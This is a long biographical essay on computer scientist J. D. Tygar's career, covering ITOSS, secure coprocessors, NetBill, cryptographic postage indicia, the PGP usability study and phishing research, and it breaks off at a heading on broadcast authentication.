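# J. D. Tygar: career and work in computer security, from Harvard and Carnegie Mellon to UC Berkeley

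## Education, academic posts, students and public service

J. D. (Doug) Tygar (1962–2020) was an American computer scientist who worked on computer security, first at Carnegie Mellon University and then at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of his reputation rests on two papers, both of which won test-of-time awards. In the first, published in 1999, he and Alma Whitten tested whether ordinary people could use the encryption program PGP. The second, from 2000, described an efficient way for the many receivers of a broadcast to check who sent it. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Justin Douglas Tygar* (2020), the PGP study helped launch usable security, the study of whether people can use security tools correctly. From 2004 he also worked on attacks against machine learning, the subject of his last book (2019).

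### Education and posts

Most of the career dates come from *Declaration of Justin Douglas Tygar, Ph.D* (2015), Tygar's statement for a patent dispute, which has his curriculum vitae attached. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at Berkeley in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Harvard in 1986, on fellowships from the National Science Foundation and IBM.

Carnegie Mellon hired him as an assistant professor in 1986, promoted him to associate professor in 1992 and gave him tenure in 1995. In 1998 he moved to Berkeley as a full professor, with a joint appointment in the computer science division and what is now the School of Information. Carnegie Mellon listed him as on leave until 2000, and he was then an adjunct professor there until 2005. He was still on the Berkeley faculty when he died unexpectedly on January 16, 2020, aged 57.

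### ITOSS, and the ideas behind the later work

Tygar's doctoral adviser was Michael Rabin, a Turing Award winner known for algorithms that make random choices. Tygar's thesis, *An Integrated Toolkit for Operating System Security*, became a joint paper. According to a National Science Foundation (1988) grant record, Tygar co-designed and implemented the toolkit, called ITOSS.

*ITOSS* (Rabin and Tygar, 1989) starts from an office problem. An organization keeps many files, and management sets rules about who may see which. Together, those rules are the organization's security policy. Once the files move onto shared computers, the operating system (the program that runs the machine and controls users' access to files) has to enforce the policy. This assumes that somebody can state the rules correctly.

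Much of what Rabin and Tygar cite is standard operating-system literature, including the Defense Department's criteria for rating secure systems, known as the Orange Book. But they also cite two pieces of mathematics that give some idea of their approach. One is Rabin's 1981 method of fingerprinting a file. Rabin treats the file's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a secret polynomial of degree k, chosen at random from those that do not factor, and keeps the remainder. If someone alters the file without knowing the secret polynomial, the remainder stays the same only if the change is a multiple of that polynomial. For a file of n bits, the chance of that is at most about n/2^k, or roughly one in 270 billion for a one-megabyte file with k = 61.

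The other is Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme for sharing a secret among several people. To let any k of them recover a number s, the person sharing it chooses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 with constant term s over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), then gives each person the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any k values determine the polynomial, and therefore s, while k − 1 values leave every possible s equally likely. A system that uses such a scheme can require several administrators to act together, so its security doesn't depend entirely on any one of them.

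At Carnegie Mellon, Tygar and his colleague Jeannette Wing worked from 1987 on Miró, a language for drawing security policies as pictures instead of writing them as code. He later wrote with Allan Heydon about checking whether a Unix system satisfied the constraints its managers intended. The grant, worth $309,500 and running from October 1988 to March 1995, mainly funded a different idea, which Tygar called self-securing programs. These were meant to run safely on machines with very little security support of their own. He planned a library of routines that programmers could add to their software without redesigning it, and a demonstration on Camelot, a transaction-processing system.

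This changes the threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, controls and wants. ITOSS starts from an office where the natural attacker is a user with an account who wants to read somebody else's files, and the operating system blocks the attempt. If the attacker can bypass the operating system, or can read and alter messages on the network, the operating system's access checks offer little protection. The program then needs to protect the data itself, which in practice means using cryptography.

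Most of Tygar's later systems combine a few cryptographic tools. One is encryption, in which a program scrambles a message using a string of bits called a key. In the simplest arrangement, the sender and receiver share a secret key, and the scrambled message looks random to anyone without it. Encryption alone does not prove who wrote a message, so the sender can attach a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two. If an attacker has changed even one bit, the tags will almost certainly differ.

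Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also make one. This is harmless between two parties who trust each other, but when a thousand receivers hold the same key, any one of them can forge messages to the rest. A digital signature avoids this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the other, which can only check them. Signatures require much more computation than MACs, and the broadcast work of 2000 was largely an attempt to avoid this extra computation.

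### Students, teaching and honors

There is no complete public list of Tygar's doctoral students. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of advisers and theses, lists ten on its page *Justin Douglas Tygar*. The degrees and years in the table come from that page, except for Rachna Dhamija's. The database omits her, but the university memorial names her as a former student. The joint work comes from Tygar's curriculum vitae.

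| Student | Doctorate | Joint work with Tygar |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Heydon | Carnegie Mellon, 1992 | Miró; checking Unix security settings |
| Bennet Yee | Carnegie Mellon, 1994 | Self-securing programs; secure hardware; electronic postage |
| Sean Smith | Carnegie Mellon, 1994 | Ordering events and recovering from failures in distributed systems |
| Howard Gobioff | Carnegie Mellon, 1999 | Smart cards; storage devices attached to networks |
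| Adrian Perrig | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 | Broadcast authentication; sensor networks |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley, 2002 | Broadcast authentication; distributing keys to large groups |
| Alma Whitten | Carnegie Mellon, 2004 | The PGP usability study |
| Rachna Dhamija | Not in the database | Why phishing works, and defenses against it |

The adjunct post probably explains how Perrig and Whitten received Carnegie Mellon degrees as Tygar's students years after he had left for Berkeley. Several of the students became professors: Smith at Dartmouth, Perrig at ETH Zurich, and Song at Berkeley, where she became Tygar's colleague. Whitten became Google's director of privacy, and Yee also went to Google.

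At least one entry in the database is doubtful. It places Jean Camp, who worked with Tygar on privacy and electronic money, at Berkeley, with no year. But Camp and Tygar were publishing together by January 1994, more than four years before he moved there, so Carnegie Mellon is much more likely. The list also looks incomplete for the Berkeley years, since it omits two of his co-authors on the 2019 book whom the memorial describes as former students.

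In their memorial, three Berkeley colleagues describe Tygar as consistent and determined in promoting the careers of women in computing, and name Song, Whitten and Dhamija as examples. He helped to create Berkeley's undergraduate course in computer security, CS 161, and co-taught its first offering. In the fall of 2002 he taught a graduate seminar on privacy, a subject he was publicly arguing that computer security neglected. Near the end of his life he helped the School of Information design and launch a master's degree in information and cybersecurity, which opened in 2018.

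The National Science Foundation gave Tygar its Presidential Young Investigator Award in 1988, two years after his doctorate. *Carnegie Magazine* gave him an outstanding professor award in 1989. He was an Okawa Foundation Fellow in 2003–04. The 2015 declaration also lists a Kyoto Fellowship, without a date.

### Committees and courts

Tygar spent much of his time advising people outside universities. He was a major contributor to the US Postal Service's draft standards for printing postage by computer. He led Berkeley's part in TRUST, a research center that the National Science Foundation funded from 2005, and ran a State Department project on software that lets people get around national firewalls, such as those in China, Iran and Syria. He also sat on the National Research Council committee that produced *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a report on the trustworthiness of information systems.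 The committee had fourteen members, including Steven Bellovin and Stephen Kent, and Fred Schneider edited the report, so it is hard to attribute any particular argument in it to Tygar.

In July 2000, Tygar wrote an expert report for Napster, a service through which people copied music files from one another's computers. Record companies had sued Napster and asked for a preliminary injunction, and they objected to all seven of the report's conclusions. Federal judges have to check that expert testimony is relevant and rests on a reliable basis in the expert's own discipline. Chief Judge Patel (2000) applied that test in *Memorandum and Order re Admissibility of Expert Reports* and excluded four of the conclusions completely and part of a fifth.

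Tygar had likened Napster to cassette decks and video recorders because they all reproduce music. Patel struck out this comparison because the case concerned the whole Napster system, including its search engine, and cassette decks have no search function. Tygar also had not tested the devices. He had compared Napster to email and web search engines as well, and concluded that it qualified for a legal safe harbor for services that act only as conduits. This was a legal opinion, Tygar was not a lawyer, and Patel had ruled the opposite way three months earlier. She excluded his views on which uses of the system were legitimate for a similar reason. She dismissed his warning that requiring authorization would turn the Web into a "centralized utility" as editorial comment on Internet policy.

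The court did admit his opinions about what the software could do. Tygar argued that the Napster program could not distinguish recordings whose owners restricted copying from those anyone could share, and that requiring it to get this information from rights-holders first was technically infeasible. The record companies replied that he had not interviewed Napster's employees, done empirical research or consulted other computer scientists. Patel wrote that the thin explanation of his method bothered her, but she admitted the opinion because of his qualifications. She also admitted his point that a watermark, a signal hidden in the sound, could carry rights information along with a recording. This was relevant to Napster's argument that the industry had acquiesced in the copying, because watermarking was a protective technology the industry had failed to develop.

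By admitting these opinions, the court agreed to consider them but did not endorse them. They also covered less than they may seem to, because Tygar said at his deposition that by "Napster" he meant the computer program, not the company. A company with employees and a list of titles can do a good deal about protected songs even if its program cannot recognize them. Patel excluded the pages in which Tygar speculated about how well humans could check for such songs, as outside his expertise, so his report left unanswered the part of the question that mattered most for the company's conduct. A University of Geneva course of June 2025 assigns the ruling's pages on Tygar in its H2O reading list, *Practicing Digital Law* (2025).

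Tygar kept closer to engineering in the 2015 patent case. Apple was challenging OpenTV's patent on filtering Internet messages, for example to keep objectionable material from children. Apple relied on an earlier patent for a switch that filtered traffic inside a local network. Tygar, working for OpenTV at $500 an hour, based his answer on the layered model that engineers use to describe networks, with raw signals at the bottom and programs such as browsers at the top. The inventors named on OpenTV's patent had told the Patent Office that their filters worked between the top two layers, to distinguish them from an earlier packet filter that worked much lower down. In Tygar's opinion, that statement limited the patent to filtering between those two layers, which the switch did not do. He added that the local network in the switch patent was not connected to the Internet.

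### Security with privacy

Tygar's most developed public position was on government surveillance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Total Information Awareness to search financial, travel, medical and communication records for signs of a planned attack. In 2002 Tygar chaired a Defense Department study group on security with privacy, whose other members chose to stay anonymous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued for documents about the program, and the only document the department released in December was this study. According to EPIC's *Previous Top News 2002* (2002), the study recommended that the department do more research on privacy, did not address policy, and described itself as "not a review of Total Information Awareness."

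Tygar set out his own views at a conference in Tokyo that same month, in *Privacy in Sensor Webs and Distributed Information Systems* (Tygar, 2002), which drew partly on his commentary to the study. He complained that computer security researchers treated privacy as a poor stepchild, and he thought the public focus on DARPA's program somewhat unfair, since commercial data brokers such as Acxiom were already ahead of it. He said he neither endorsed nor criticized the program. But he assumed that some government system of the kind would be built and asked how researchers could limit the damage, so the paper offers little to readers who think no such system should exist.

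His main proposal was selective revelation. An analyst queries private records through a barrier that at first returns only a statistic, a category, or a yes or no. For example, the analyst might ask whether anybody has recently bought unusual quantities of certain chemicals and also rented a large truck. If the answer is yes, the analyst takes it to a judge or a similar authority, who decides whether it justifies releasing a name. Each further disclosure must be justified by the earlier results.

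Tygar required that the first answer leak no private information. This is difficult because an analyst who may repeat the chemicals question county by county, and then street by street, can narrow the search to one household using only yes-or-no answers. Tygar himself pointed out that the records would sit in many separate databases, so each database would need its own barrier, and all the barriers would have to work together.

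Because analysts can misuse even a well-designed system, he also wanted tamper-evident records of every query, kept across organizations. He thought such audits would probably have exposed a spy like Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, very early on. But the audit trail is itself enormous and highly sensitive, since foreign intelligence services would want to know what American analysts are searching for. Finding the improper queries in it is another data-mining problem of the same kind as the first.

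The remaining proposal was to label data with the rules that apply to it, so that software could apply them or at least explain them to a confused official. The Orange Book had already relied on labels, an attempt Tygar called a spectacular failure. He expected labels to work better as advice to people than as absolute controls on access, but he had no good answer for how to label derived data, such as a summary of private records, which is often less sensitive than the records themselves but occasionally more so.

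He also worried that people would adapt to surveillance. Before 2001 frequent fliers tried to board first. When airport searches began to fall more heavily on the people at the front of the line, experienced travelers aimed to be about tenth. Tygar expected the same of anybody under surveillance, innocent people included, and feared that evasion would lead analysts to dig deeper into private data, which would lead to more evasion. He suggested testing policies beforehand on synthetic data, and even in commercial multiplayer games such as EverQuest, where real people would have a reason to work around the rules. A year later he was still making the case in Washington, as one of four speakers on privacy-protecting technologies at a consultation that the Center for Democracy & Technology held with the conservative Heritage Foundation on December 1, 2003.

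## Secure hardware and electronic payment at Carnegie Mellon

Tygar's plan for self-securing programs became Strongbox, a system he built with his doctoral student Bennet Yee on top of the Mach operating system. Strongbox had to protect programs on a computer whose disk and network an attacker might control, for example by taking the disk out, changing its files on another machine and putting it back. It therefore relied on the operating system for very little. Yee writes in *Bennet's Research Summary* that Strongbox assumed that programs can compute in private, that Mach's basic routines for starting programs and managing their memory work correctly, and that certain mathematical problems, such as breaking the DES cipher, are hard.

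Two special programs ran on every machine. The secure loader started all other programs. Before running a file, it compared the file's fingerprint with a stored one. It also gave each new program a fresh secret for proving its identity. The white pages server was a directory that matched names with the data needed to check those proofs. The proofs used a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets a program prove that it has its secret without revealing it.

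An attacker who can change a program on disk can also change its stored fingerprint, so Strongbox protected the fingerprints with a key. The key couldn't sit unprotected on the same disk, so a trusted operator had to enter it at each machine at startup, over a connection that nobody could tap. This was reasonable in a staffed machine room, but not in a public cluster of workstations. Strongbox also couldn't stop a machine's owner from reading a licensed program out of memory and copying it.

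### Dyad

Yee and Tygar's next system, Dyad, replaced the operator with a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a tamper-resistant case that keeps its keys and program safe even from the machine's owner. In their design, the case holds a processor, read-only memory, memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and often encryption circuits. Data can enter and leave only through one interface. Someone who breaks in may learn how the device works, but the break-in erases its secrets.

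The hardware came from IBM, whose researchers had built protected boards called µABYSS and Citadel. Yee ported Mach to a Citadel prototype, and he and Tygar worked out what a general-purpose computer could do with such a device.

At start-up, the coprocessor takes control first. It fingerprints the boot program, the core of the operating system and the system utilities, and compares the results with values in its protected memory before letting the main processor continue. The operating system then enforces the security policy, while the coprocessor provides services such as encryption and further integrity checks.

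A trusted floppy disk could run a similar check, but it cannot store a secret securely. Tygar and Yee preferred Karp–Rabin fingerprints, which depend on a secret polynomial, as the fingerprints in ITOSS do. The security of these fingerprints has a firmer mathematical basis than that of checksums whose strength researchers had only conjectured.

Each coprocessor has its own key pair. The private key never leaves the case, so the owner can't read it. A certificate confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine device. A software company can then encrypt a program so that only that coprocessor can decrypt and run it. The owner can copy the encrypted file but can't use the copy with another coprocessor. If the program is too large for the protected memory, the coprocessor encrypts the parts it isn't using and stores them on the ordinary disk.

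All this depends on the case, which IBM's engineers made by wrapping the circuit board in many loose layers of fine wire and setting it in epoxy. A drill would break a wire, and a sensing circuit would then erase the memory. A solvent would destroy the wires before it got through the epoxy. Very cold memory chips keep their contents without power, so a thief could try to freeze the package, disable the battery and read the chips. Temperature sensors trigger the erasure before that can happen, provided the package is bulky enough not to freeze at once. The engineers also added alumina or silica to the epoxy to protect against ultraviolet lasers, because the added material absorbs the light and heats up until a wire breaks.

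Tygar and Yee assumed that the case was secure, though they admitted that a government agency or a very large company might be able to break it. Some attacks leave the case intact. An attacker may imitate a healthy host well enough to pass the start-up check, or read data from the host's ordinary memory while the main processor is using it. A thief may swap the whole coprocessor for a fake, so users need a smart card or a network service that can test whether it is genuine. In *Trusted Computing Platforms*, Sean Smith, another of Tygar's former students, also covers timing and power attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from how long a device takes to compute or how much electricity it uses. An alarm that detects drilling does not stop these attacks.

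In *Secure Coprocessors in Electronic Commerce Applications*, Yee and Tygar (1995) pointed out that if a payment card has no screen of its own, the customer can't check what it signs. A dishonest shop's terminal could display a price of $1.98 for watch batteries while the card signs an order for a $10,000 gold watch. The signature would be valid, and the customer would have trouble disowning it.

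Tygar and Yee also built electronic cash on Dyad. Each coprocessor stores its users' balances, and two coprocessors exchange money over an encrypted channel, with a protocol that changes both balances or neither. No bank has to take part in the sale. Apart from the coprocessor's physical case, the weak point is recovery. If administrators restore balances from backups, a user can make a backup, spend the money, destroy the coprocessor and ask for the money again. Tygar and Yee proposed careful auditing to prevent this, which brings back some of the human procedure that Dyad was supposed to remove.

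Dyad was a research system, but commercial coprocessors followed. Yee wrote in *Secure Coprocessors Research* that IBM's 4758, announced in the summer of 1997, embodied many of the ideas from this work. Steve White of IBM Research had sat on the committee for Yee's thesis, *Using Secure Coprocessors* (1994). But IBM had been building such devices before Dyad, so it is hard to say how much of the 4758 came from Carnegie Mellon. Tygar later used the commercial hardware in an auction system he designed with Adrian Perrig, Smith and Dawn Song, which they presented in 2001. A programmable coprocessor runs the auction, so bidders and sellers don't have to trust the auctioneer.

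### A ten-cent purchase with NetBill

Tygar developed NetBill with Marvin Sirbu and others at Carnegie Mellon to sell cheap information over the Internet, such as single journal pages. It relied on a trusted central server instead. Ordinary card payments cost too much for such small sales, so NetBill kept accounts for customers and merchants and combined many sales into larger bank or card transactions. In *NetBill*, Sirbu and Tygar (1995) put the transaction cost at around one cent for a ten-cent item.

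Cox, Tygar and Sirbu (1995), in *NetBill Security and Transaction Protocol*, set out a purchase in eight messages. Suppose a customer wants a journal page that costs ten cents:

1. The customer asks the merchant for a price. She can make a bid, or attach proof that she belongs to a group that gets a discount.
2. The merchant quotes ten cents and gives the transaction a number.
3. The customer accepts by asking for the page.
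4. The merchant encrypts the page with a new key and sends it without the key. He adds a checksum of the encrypted page and a unique payment number containing the time.
5. The customer recomputes the checksum. If it matches, she signs a payment order that includes the price, the product, the checksum and the payment number, and sends it to the merchant.
6. The merchant adds the decryption key, signs the whole order and sends it to the NetBill server.
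7. The server checks the signatures, the customer's balance and whether the payment number is new and recent. If all is well, it moves ten cents between the accounts and sends the merchant a signed receipt containing the key.
8. The merchant forwards the receipt, and the customer decrypts the page.

If the connection fails after message 4, the customer has an unreadable file and the merchant has no money. She hasn't signed anything, so either side can abandon the purchase. If the connection fails after message 7, she has paid but has no key. She then sends the payment number to NetBill, which returns the receipt with the key in it. This works even if the merchant has disappeared, because the merchant had to give NetBill the key to be paid.

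A failure between messages 5 and 6 is more awkward. The customer has signed, which Cox and colleagues call her point of no return, but the merchant may or may not submit the order. She can ask NetBill, but if it has no record of the sale, she can't withdraw her signature and has to wait until the payment number is too old for the server to accept.

NetBill also can't verify the page's quality. A merchant could encrypt a worthless page, and the customer would find out only after paying. The server's records would then let a human arbitrator decrypt exactly what the merchant sent and order a refund. This evidence is strong, but few people would go to arbitration over a ten-cent purchase. The protocol doesn't cover false advertising, and Cox and colleagues left such complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

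Competitors doubted NetBill's stated price of one cent on a ten-cent page. *The Millicent Protocol for Inexpensive Electronic Commerce*, which described a rival system, grouped NetBill with systems suited to purchases of $5 or $10 and up, because these typically cost several cents per transaction plus a percentage. Even one cent would be a tenth of the page's price, and the figure came from NetBill's designers, not from use in a large market.

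Cox and colleagues planned a wide-scale test of NetBill starting in 1996. In July of that year, Su and Tygar still described NetBill in *Building Blocks for Atomicity in Electronic Commerce* (1996) as a system that Carnegie Mellon was building. In his 2015 declaration, Tygar listed it in the past tense among the systems he had helped to build, and he didn't mention any commercial users. It is unclear what happened to NetBill between 1996 and 2015.

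### Atomicity and anonymity

NetBill's handling of broken connections is an example of atomicity, the property that a transaction happens completely or not at all. Database designers had long required atomicity, but Tygar (1996) complained in *Atomicity in Electronic Commerce* that much of the work on electronic commerce ignored it. He distinguished three levels of atomicity.

Money atomicity means that a payment neither creates nor destroys money. If a customer's bank subtracts $20 from her account, but its message telling the merchant's bank to add $20 gets lost, the money has vanished. Goods atomicity means that the merchant gets paid if and only if the customer gets the goods. A web shop that charges a card before sending a file violates goods atomicity whenever the file doesn't arrive. Certified delivery means that both sides can also prove exactly what the merchant delivered.

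NetBill meets the first requirement because one server changes both balances in one database. It meets the second because the key reaches the server with the payment order. For the third, both parties sign the checksum of the encrypted page, and the server keeps the key that decrypts the page. To look for violations automatically, Tygar and colleagues also ran simplified versions of NetBill and a digital cash protocol through a model checker, a program that searches a protocol's possible states for one that breaks a stated rule. In *Model Checking Electronic Commerce* (1996), they reported finding several problems in proposed commerce protocols this way.

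The digital cash protocols they had in mind descended from work by David Chaum. In his scheme, a bank issues electronic tokens that customers can spend anonymously. Since anyone can copy a token, each one also contains the customer's hidden identity, which is revealed only if she spends the token twice. If the network fails just as she pays, she doesn't know whether the merchant has the token. If she treats it as spent, she may lose her money. If she spends it again and the merchant did receive it, the system exposes her as a counterfeiter, though she did nothing dishonest.

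The standard remedy in databases is two-phase commit. A coordinator asks all the parties whether they are ready, and tells them to make the change permanent only if everyone agrees. Otherwise they all undo their work. However, the coordinator has to know and record who the parties are, which an anonymous customer wants to prevent. The method also assumes that a faulty party just stops responding, but a dishonest customer or merchant may lie.

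In 1995 Yee and Tygar thought that safety and anonymity were "inherently at odds," and they considered Chaum's choice of anonymity wrong for real systems. They also criticized NetBill, whose server kept a complete record of every customer's purchases. NetBill offered pseudonyms, but these hid customers only from merchants. Tygar co-wrote both the paper making this criticism and the NetBill protocol paper, and both appeared at the same workshop that July.

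A year later he had changed his mind about the conflict, at least in principle. In *Anonymous Atomic Transactions*, he, Jean Camp, Michael Harkavy and Yee presented protocols that were both anonymous and atomic, but they did not propose using the protocols as they stood. The paper ends with two obstacles, efficiency and a US money-laundering law. Parts of the protocol might break the law's record-keeping rules for transactions over $100. Camp, Tygar and Harkavy patented a related method as *Anonymous certified delivery*.

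### Postage from a laser printer

Tygar's 1996 paper on atomicity gave two examples of highly atomic electronic cash, NetBill and postage. A postage meter is a kind of wallet that stores the credit left and the total value it has printed. Printing a mark subtracts its value from the credit and adds it to the total, so the sum of the two stays constant until the next refill.

Postage meters at the time were easily cheated with a rubber stamp or color photocopier that imitated the printed mark, and owners could tamper with the machine to get free postage. In *Cryptographic Postage Indicia* (1996), Tygar, Yee and Heintze cited losses of substantially more than $100 million a year and over 82,000 meters reported lost or stolen. They proposed attaching a secure device to an ordinary computer and laser printer to digitally sign each mark. The printer would put the signed data on the envelope as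 a two-dimensional bar code of at most about one square inch.

| Data in the mark | Bytes | What the post office can check |
|---|---|---|
| Meter number and type | 6 | Whether the meter is on a list of stolen ones |
| Postage | 2 | How much the sender paid |
| Date and time | 7 | Whether the mark is too old |
| Running count of items | 4 | Whether a number appears twice |
| Total printed and credit left | 8 | Whether they fit the meter's account |
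| Address where the mail enters the system | 5 | Whether it entered at the right place |
| Return address | 5 | Whether it matches the envelope |
| Destination address | 5 | Whether it matches the envelope |

These come to 42 bytes, although Tygar and colleagues give the total as 38. Either total fits easily in the 128 bytes they allowed. They chose RSA signatures because these are quick to check, and post offices check far more marks than any one customer prints. NetBill signed its receipts with DSA instead, because its server had to produce signatures quickly.

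To forge a new postage mark, an attacker needs the private key, which the device erases if anyone breaks in. Copying is harder to stop because a copied signature is still valid. But each mark names one destination and soon goes out of date, so a copy works only on letters sent to the same address within a short time. The post office will notice the repeated count if it scans every item, but it has to rely on statistics if it scans only a sample. For example, if it scans one letter in a hundred and a meter's account shows 20,000 letters, it should find about 200 of them. If it finds 400, somebody is probably copying marks. This method works well against large mailers but poorly against a person who copies a few marks.

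Some of the data creates a privacy problem, because a competitor who receives two successive mailings from a company could subtract one item count from the other and learn the size of the company's mailing list. Tygar and colleagues wanted only the Postal Service to be able to read those numbers. They also allowed a less secure version that omits the destination address, for stand-alone meters that have no access to it.

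The Postal Service partly funded this research, and its Information Based Indicia Program, according to Tygar and colleagues, "adopted the principal design features of our model." In 2015 Tygar said he had designed cryptographic postage standards for the Service. These are his own accounts, but the later specifications are consistent with them. USPS's draft *Information-Based Indicia Program (IBIP)* (2000) cites the same bar code format, RSA and the federal standard for secure cryptographic hardware, though it also cites other signature schemes. Tygar and colleagues credited an earlier outline of signed postage to a researcher named Pastor, but thought that version would have needed an impractical national database of every mark examined.

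Unlike Dyad, this design led to a product the public could buy. Route Fifty's *USPS will use a PKI to manage electronic postage* (1998) described bar codes holding the postage, the user's license, both ZIP codes, and the date and time. Route Fifty's *Postal Service digitizes stamp sales via the Internet* (1999) reported that customers of the resulting service, PC Postage, connected to an approved vendor's website, paid by card or bank transfer, and either downloaded the postage to their computers or left the balance on the vendor's site. Tygar and colleagues had expected the balance to stay in the user's office, protected by a leased tamper-proof device, but the second option moved it elsewhere. Yee later simplified the postal design for event tickets that people could print at home, and tested it publicly at the Birch Aquarium.

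## Usable security and broadcast authentication

After helping to fund Tygar's postage research, the Postal Service helped fund his study of email encryption with Alma Whitten, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) examined PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. The university memorial dates the paper to 2005, when Whitten and Tygar reprinted it as a book chapter.

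Whitten and Tygar argued that security software needs its own interface design methods, because those that work for ordinary consumer software won't make it secure. PGP 5.0 was a good test case because it looked well designed by ordinary standards. It had labeled buttons with icons, and its marketing promised to make cryptography accessible to novices. If novices still failed with it, ordinary good design was probably not enough.

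### The PGP study

Whitten and Tygar call security software usable if the people who are expected to use it:

- reliably find out which security tasks they need to perform;
- can work out how to perform them;
- don't make dangerous errors; and
- are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it.

Security makes this difficult in several ways. People sit down to send email, not to manage keys, so they put off learning about security or assume it is working. The software can't easily warn a user of a mistake, because only she knows what she wants to protect. An attacker may already have a secret that was exposed even briefly, so the user can't undo the exposure as she could undo an edit in a word processor.

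PGP uses key pairs for encryption as well as signatures. To send a colleague a private message, the sender encrypts it with the colleague's public key, and only the colleague's private key can decrypt it.

Whitten and Tygar first did a cognitive walkthrough, stepping through the program as a novice would. They found that the icons didn't distinguish public keys from private ones. An ordinary key both locks and unlocks, so a user might expect to decrypt anything she had encrypted. The quill pen icon for signing didn't show that signing needs a private key. When a user tried to delete a key, PGP displayed the same confirmation prompt for public and private keys. Losing a private key with no backup makes all the mail encrypted for it permanently unreadable, whereas a lost public key is easy to replace.

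They then tested the program on twelve people aged 20 to 49. All were experienced with email and had at least some college education, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send the candidate's itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five team members. Participants had 90 minutes, the manuals and a short lesson on the email program. The experimenter answered their messages, posing as the team members, and told them if they had exposed the itinerary or used the wrong key.

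Four of the twelve participants managed to send correctly signed and encrypted email to the team. Seven at first encrypted the message only with their own public keys, so the recipients couldn't read it, and just two of them corrected the mistake in time. Another participant generated a key pair for each team member and encrypted the message with those, and one never worked out how to encrypt.

The success rate is even lower if every recipient must be able to read the message. One of the five team members had an older type of key and couldn't decrypt a message encrypted for the whole group. Of the four successful participants, one avoided this problem by writing to each person separately and another solved it after a complaint. The other two never got a readable copy to that team member.

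Three participants sent the itinerary unencrypted. Whitten and Tygar conclude that these people thought they had encrypted it, but their results support this for only one of them, since the other two realized their mistake immediately.

Twelve people are too few to estimate how often the public would fail. Four successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate from about 10% to 65%, and even that range assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. But a sample of twelve can reveal severe problems, which Whitten and Tygar were looking for. The experimenter's emails also made the task easier than it would have been for someone working alone. However, because participants had instructions to sign and encrypt, the test couldn't show whether people would notice the need for encryption themselves, which is the first part of the definition.

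The claim about design methods has less support. Whitten and Tygar didn't build a second interface using security-specific methods and compare the two. A conventional usability test would probably also have caught some of the faults they found. For example, PGP displayed "encoding" while it was encrypting, and its backup window told users to save their keys somewhere other than the main hard drive but offered the main PGP folder as the default.

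Their best evidence is that all three people who exposed the itinerary did so while exploring the program. People learn most software this way, but here one wrong click sent out the secret. This is a good reason to hold security software to a stricter standard, though designers might be able to meet it with familiar methods. USENIX, which published the paper, gave it a Test of Time Award in 2015.

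### Later tests of encrypted email

Sheng et al. ran a pilot study of PGP 9 seven years after the original paper. Users still had trouble managing keys. They also had a new problem, because PGP 9 encrypted and decrypted so automatically that they weren't sure whether a message they received had been encrypted.

More than fifteen years after the first study, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* tested Mailvelope, which adds PGP to webmail in the browser. The test was harder in one respect because two novices had to write to each other, with no experimenter playing a competent correspondent. Nine of the ten pairs failed. According to BuzzFeed News, only one of those nine exchanged public keys. One participant said of using it outside the laboratory, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

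People did much better with Private WebMail, in which a server manages the keys. It scored higher on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, than any earlier secure email tool. Its developers compared a version that encrypted automatically with one that made users encrypt by hand, and found no difference in how well people understood the system or avoided mistakes. This suggests that the main difficulty is managing keys rather than encrypting by hand.

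However, whoever runs a server that holds users' keys may be able to read their mail, which PGP is designed to prevent. Whitten and Tygar had hoped to simplify the software without weakening its security. Private WebMail is simpler but less secure. In a later review of the field, Ruoti et al. still called for more research on usable key management.

### Why phishing works

Tygar next studied how people judge whether a website is genuine. Phishing sites imitate banks and shops to collect passwords and other personal information. For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Rachna Dhamija, Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 students and university staff a series of websites and asked which were fraudulent. Dhamija had recently finished her doctorate at Berkeley, where Tygar and Hearst were on the faculty.

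The test used seven genuine sites, nine copies of real phishing sites and three fakes that the researchers built with more advanced tricks. A twentieth site tested how people reacted to a browser warning about its certificate, the signed statement that links a site's public key to its owner. Participants could click around as they normally would, and they explained their reasoning aloud.

On average, participants judged 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly, so they were wrong about 40% of the time. Someone who called every site a fake would have scored 12. The participants didn't know how many fakes to expect, but they knew to look for them, and people are less suspicious in ordinary life.

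The most successful fake site copied the home page of Bank of the West. It used the address "bankofthevvest.com," with two v's in place of the w, and fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Many liked the page's animated bear, and one thought it would have taken a lot of effort to copy. One person who was fooled had an account at the bank, had expert knowledge of security, and had used all the browser's security indicators.

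Five participants judged sites only by the content of the page and ignored the address bar and the rest of the browser. They had the five lowest scores and were wrong 60% of the time. The paper's abstract is misleading because it seems to give this group's error rate as 40%, which is the average for all participants. One participant in this group tested sites by typing in her user name and password. She thought passwords, unlike financial information, were harmless to give away.

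Fifteen of the 22 participants accepted the certificate without reading the warning, and only one could correctly explain his choice. Participants also distrusted some genuine sites. Seventeen rejected a real E*Trade page for mobile users, which had a plain design and an address belonging to another company.

Dhamija and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and age, sex, education or hours of computer use. But with only 22 people, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and they said a larger study was needed.

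In 2005 Dhamija and Tygar proposed a defense called Dynamic Security Skins. The browser and the genuine server each compute the same abstract image, and the user checks that the two match. A personal photograph marks the real password window. An attacker can't easily predict the images, but the defense still depends on the user checking them.

### Authenticating a broadcast

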